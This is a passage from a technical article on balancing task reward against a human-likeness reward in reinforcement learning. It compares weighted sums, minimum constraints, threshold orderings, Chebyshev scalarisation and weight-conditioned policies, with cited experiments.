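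People's judgements can also limit w. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for rewards. One is that when people agree that one outcome is better than another, the reward should rank them the same way. In the earlier example, policy A is at (0.9, 0.5) and policy B is at (0.6, 0.8). If the designer prefers B to A, w must be above 0.5. If the designer also prefers A to a policy at (0.5, 0.7), w must be below 0.67. But if the designer prefers C, at (0.7, 0.6), to both A and B, no weight fits, and the designer needs a different rule.

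### What happens when people tune weights by hand

Some weights hardly matter. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles (*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, 2025). In one task the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward had a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for distance from it and a penalty for effort, each with its own weight.

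The arm succeeded less than a quarter of the time with only the bonus or only the distance penalty. With both and no effort penalty, it succeeded every time at bonus weights from 0.5 to 100, although training took twice as long at 100 as at 8. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference.

The effort weight had a narrower safe range. Selder and colleagues tried four ways of measuring effort. With three of them, the arm failed the task at weights above 10, pressing at most the nearest button. This is probably because the bonus and the distance penalty both encourage reaching the button, while the easiest way to save effort is to stay still. A human reward could likewise support the task or conflict with it. A stress signal that warns of walls mostly encourages the behaviour a driving task requires, so its weight may have a wide safe range, but an arousal reward that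 an agent can collect at the start of a level conflicts with making progress.

A suitable weight also depends on how many times the agent can collect the reward. When the arm had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus at every step, a bonus weight of 8 made tracking worse, while weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well. Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need one exact set of weights. However, their experiments used no imitation reward, and they judged from videos whether the movements looked plausible.

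Trial and error is riskier when designers adjust what the reward means. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 22 of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

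Of the participants, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both. Under that reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had ranked the situations from good to bad without considering how the rewards would add up over time. A designer who picks w by comparing single moments of play could make the same mistake.

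A reward can also work well with one training method and poorly with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task, then changed the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order. The experiment used one small grid world, but the result suggests repeating a sweep of w after changing the algorithm.

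Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and found that at least 13 rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. They advise writing the true reward separately from any reward added only to help learning. The designer of a blend therefore has to decide whether the human reward is only a learning aid or part of the goal. If it is only a learning aid, the designer can tune w freely and judge the agent by T alone. If resemblance is part of the goal, changing w changes the goal, so a better training curve does not justify the change.

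### Naming a minimum

Instead of a weight, a designer can set a minimum level of human-likeness, h:

maximise T subject to H ≥ h

With h = 0.6, A fails and C's task reward of 0.7 beats B's 0.6, so the rule selects C, which no weight can do. If the agent may choose at random between A and B before each game, it can do better still by playing A two-thirds of the time, for an average of (0.8, 0.6).

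A standard way to train such an agent turns the minimum back into a weight. The agent maximises

T + μ(H − h)

where μ, the multiplier, starts at zero. After each round of training, the algorithm adds a small multiple of h − H to μ, but never lets μ fall below zero. The multiplier therefore rises while the agent falls short of the minimum and drops when it has human-likeness to spare. Since h is a constant, the agent is maximising a weighted sum with w = μ/(1 + μ).

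Suppose h = 0.7 and the algorithm adds exactly h − H to μ each round. At first the agent plays like A, whose H is 0.5, so μ rises by 0.2 a round. Once μ passes 1, which is equivalent to w = 0.5, B has the higher total, so the agent switches to B. B's H is 0.8, so μ then falls by 0.1 a round. The algorithm therefore keeps μ near the switching weight without the designer having to find it. The agent plays like A about a third of the time and like B the rest, which averages to the required 0.7. But a designer who keeps only the last policy gets either A, which falls below the minimum, or B, which exceeds it.

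Rescaling the human reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour here if the designer rescales h by the same factor. For example, doubling both the human reward and h just halves the multiplier.

A minimum is easier to choose than an exchange rate when there is a reference point, such as a legal limit or the level that people reach, but it still requires measurements. In *Endless Runner*, random play already exceeds a minimum of 0.7. Among the five kinds of trained agent, a minimum of 0.76 selects the one trained at w = 0.75, which has a task reward of 0.69. Raising the minimum to 0.77, the human average, leaves only the arousal-only agent, which has a task reward of 0.25, even though the 0.01 increase is smaller than the uncertainty in H. None of the trained agents averaged 0.8, so a minimum that high could make μ grow without limit, and the agent could give up on points and still fall short.

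The weight is easier to choose when both rewards can be expressed in money. Knox and colleagues propose a currency as the unit of reward for driving. This would suit fuel, delays and repairs, but it is harder to put a price on a more human-like turn.

### Thresholds and worst shortfalls

A close relative of the minimum is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which improves one objective up to a threshold and only then considers the other. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, gives the rule in terms of capped values. For human-likeness it becomes:

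choose the highest min(H, h), and break ties by the highest T

With h = 0.6, the capped values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for both B and C, and C wins the tie on task reward. The rule differs from a plain minimum when no policy reaches the threshold. At h = 0.85, the constrained problem has no solution, while this rule picks B, the most human-like policy.

For Chebyshev scalarisation, the ideal point combines the best T with the best H, here (0.9, 0.8), and the rule is:

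minimise max[(1 − w)(0.9 − T), w(0.8 − H)]

At w = 0.5, the larger shortfall is 0.15 for A and for B but 0.10 for C. The rule selects C at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so it can select a point in a dent in the front. It still needs a weight, which still depends on the scale of the rewards.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Best average if the agent may mix A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | A or B, tied | Any mixture, all tied |
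| Highest T with H ≥ 0.6 | C | (0.8, 0.6) |
| H up to 0.6, then T | C | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Chebyshev, w = 0.5 | C | (0.75, 0.65) |

### Letting the weight depend on the situation

The weight can also change from moment to moment:

reward = (1 − w(s))T + w(s)H

where s is the agent's current situation. (Weights that fall during training depend on the agent's progress instead.) Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, used this idea to mix two exploration rewards, one for reaching situations that a vision-language model judged interesting and one for trying things with uncertain results. The weight on uncertainty was low until the predicted interest passed a threshold, then rose. An agent in a dungeon game would therefore go to a key first and experiment once it got there.

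Even a fixed weight can produce different behaviour in different places. Suppose a game has a crowded half and a quiet half, and the agent can change style between them. Switching from A's higher-scoring style to B's more human one loses 0.25 of task reward and gains 0.1 of human reward in the crowded half, but loses 0.05 and gains 0.2 in the quiet half. The switch raises the weighted sum when w is above 0.71 in the crowded half and above 0.2 in the quiet half. At w = 0.5, the agent therefore uses A's style in the crowded half and B's in the quiet half, for a total task reward of 0.85 and human reward of 0.7.

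A designer who needs believable play in the crowd could set w(s) to 0.8 there and 0.1 in the quiet half. The agent then does the reverse, and its total is (0.65, 0.6). This is worse on both original rewards, so the varying weight makes sense only if human-likeness matters more in the crowd. An agent that controls where it goes may also exploit the varying weight by lingering wherever it favours the easier reward.

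### What non-linear rules cost

With a weighted sum, the value of a game is the sum of the values of its parts, so the agent can choose its next step without knowing what it has already earned. Thresholds and Chebyshev scalarisation don't have this property. Suppose the objective is the smaller of total T and total H. If the first half of a game earns (0.4, 0) and the second half earns (0, 0.4), each half alone is worth nothing, but the whole game is worth 0.4. The agent therefore has to know what it earned in the first half to choose well in the second.

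A record of past rewards may not be enough when chance is involved. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a spaceship that must deliver cargo and return as fast as possible, with at least an 88% chance of success. The best fixed plan is to take a fast, risky route out and a slow, safe route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

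An agent that applies the threshold at each decision doesn't find this plan. On the way back, it applies the threshold to the return leg alone, even though the limit was for the whole trip. The risky route has a 90% chance of success, which passes, so the agent takes it. It therefore has to take the slow route out to keep the whole trip above 88%. This plan also succeeds 90% of the time, but it takes 19.9 units.

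Dornheim notes that a common form of threshold learning also requires the reward with the threshold to arrive only at the end of an episode. An arousal reward given in every time window breaks this condition. A designer could instead give the average arousal reward at the end of the game, but the agent would then wait longer for feedback.

The designer also has to decide whether a rule applies to the average over many games or to each game. A half-and-half mixture of A and B averages (0.75, 0.65), for a Chebyshev shortfall of 0.075, which is less than C's 0.10. But if every game played in A's or B's style earns that policy's rewards, the shortfall in each game is 0.15, and C is better. A designer who cares about every game should apply the rule to each one. With a weighted sum, both approaches give the same ranking.

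Methods that adjust the whole policy at once avoid the spaceship's problem, but they may need more data. They estimate average returns from a limited number of games, and errors that would cancel out in a weighted sum can leave a bias when the formula is non-linear. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this bias explains why earlier guarantees were so poor. Under those guarantees, cutting the remaining error to a tenth took about 10,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for a single reward. Their corrected method brings this down to 100 times, as does a standard method if the formula is sufficiently smooth. Their proof requires a formula whose slope changes gradually, so it doesn't cover the Chebyshev rule, which has a sharp corner where the larger shortfall switches from one reward to the other.

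### One agent for many weights

A designer who isn't sure which w to use can train a policy that takes it as an input. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a new weight, gives it to the network along with the game state, and trains the network on the two rewards blended using that weight. Afterwards, the designer can vary w and watch how the agent plays. Shu and colleagues use a second network to generate all the policy's parameters from a chosen weight. On seven simulated robot tasks, this approach had the best overall results of three methods and the fewest parameters to train. An earlier method stored more than 1,000 separate policies for one task with three objectives.

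The main danger is that the network learns one safe compromise and uses it whatever the weights are. Ambadkar and colleagues found that some earlier methods produced only one or two distinct compromises on simulated walking tasks. They delayed the point at which training combines the objectives and added a term that pushes the policy's behaviour to change in proportion to the change in weights. The table shows each method's weighted reward, averaged over many choices of weights, after the same number of training steps.

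| Task | Objectives | Best earlier method | Ambadkar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2 | 234 | 248 |
| Hopper | 3 | 162 | 176 |
| Ant | 2 | 216 | 398 |
| Ant | 3 | 136 | 222 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 367 | 556 |
| Building | 9 | 3,440 | 3,500 |

The gains are large for Ant and Humanoid and small on the other tasks. Without the extra term, the Humanoid policy collapsed to a single behaviour. The best policy changes only at certain weights, so between those weights the term can, in principle, encourage changes in behaviour that bring no extra reward. None of these tasks had a human-imitation reward, so it remains to be seen whether an adjustable weight between points and arousal would work as well.

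Testing many closely spaced weights would require much less compute with a single network that takes the weight as an input, but a sudden change in behaviour could then come from either the network or the game. Training separate agents at a few weights on either side of the change would help show which caused it.

### Is a single number enough?

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether an agent's goals should ever be reduced to one number. Silver, Singh and colleagues argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including imitation. They say that a single reward can combine weighted objectives, and that it can also come from human feedback, which allows for vague goals such as "I'll know it when I see it".

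On this view, choosing w is part of stating the problem, and the agent then only needs to maximise the weighted sum. People could also watch whole sessions and rate them, which would replace the formula with their overall judgement. A separate human reward might even be unnecessary if the task itself required human-like behaviour. Driving among people may require it, but *Endless Runner* does not, since its score doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

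Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a single reward is sufficient for an agent to learn to imitate, but they object to fixing the trade-off in advance. Randomised policies partly answer their objection about concave fronts. They also argue that no single number can represent a strict priority of one objective over another. An agent that sees only the total also can't adapt when people change their minds about what matters.

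The objection about strict priority is correct in general but matters less when there are only a few policies to choose from. Among A, B and C, a designer who puts human-likeness first and uses points only to break ties would choose B, and any w above 0.5 also selects B.

The argument about changing goals is stronger. An agent trained on a fixed weighted sum needs retraining when the weight changes, whereas one that learns about T and H separately can offer several policies immediately. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and adjust the choice. Keeping the rewards separate also makes a bad outcome easier to explain, because reviewers can see which trade-off led to it and what would have happened under another.

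The agent can still follow only one policy at a time, so somebody must eventually rank the options. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about who ranks them and when. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers who train a self-driving car are usually not experts in law or ethics and may not be responsible for how others use it. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents among those with an interest in how the car drives, and note that the right balance may differ between regions.

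Sweeping the weight can rule out dominated policies and measure the tradeoff between task reward and human imitation among the rest, but it can't determine which remaining policy a studio should choose. With the same measurements, a studio looking for exploits and a studio studying how its customers will feel could rightly choose different agents.
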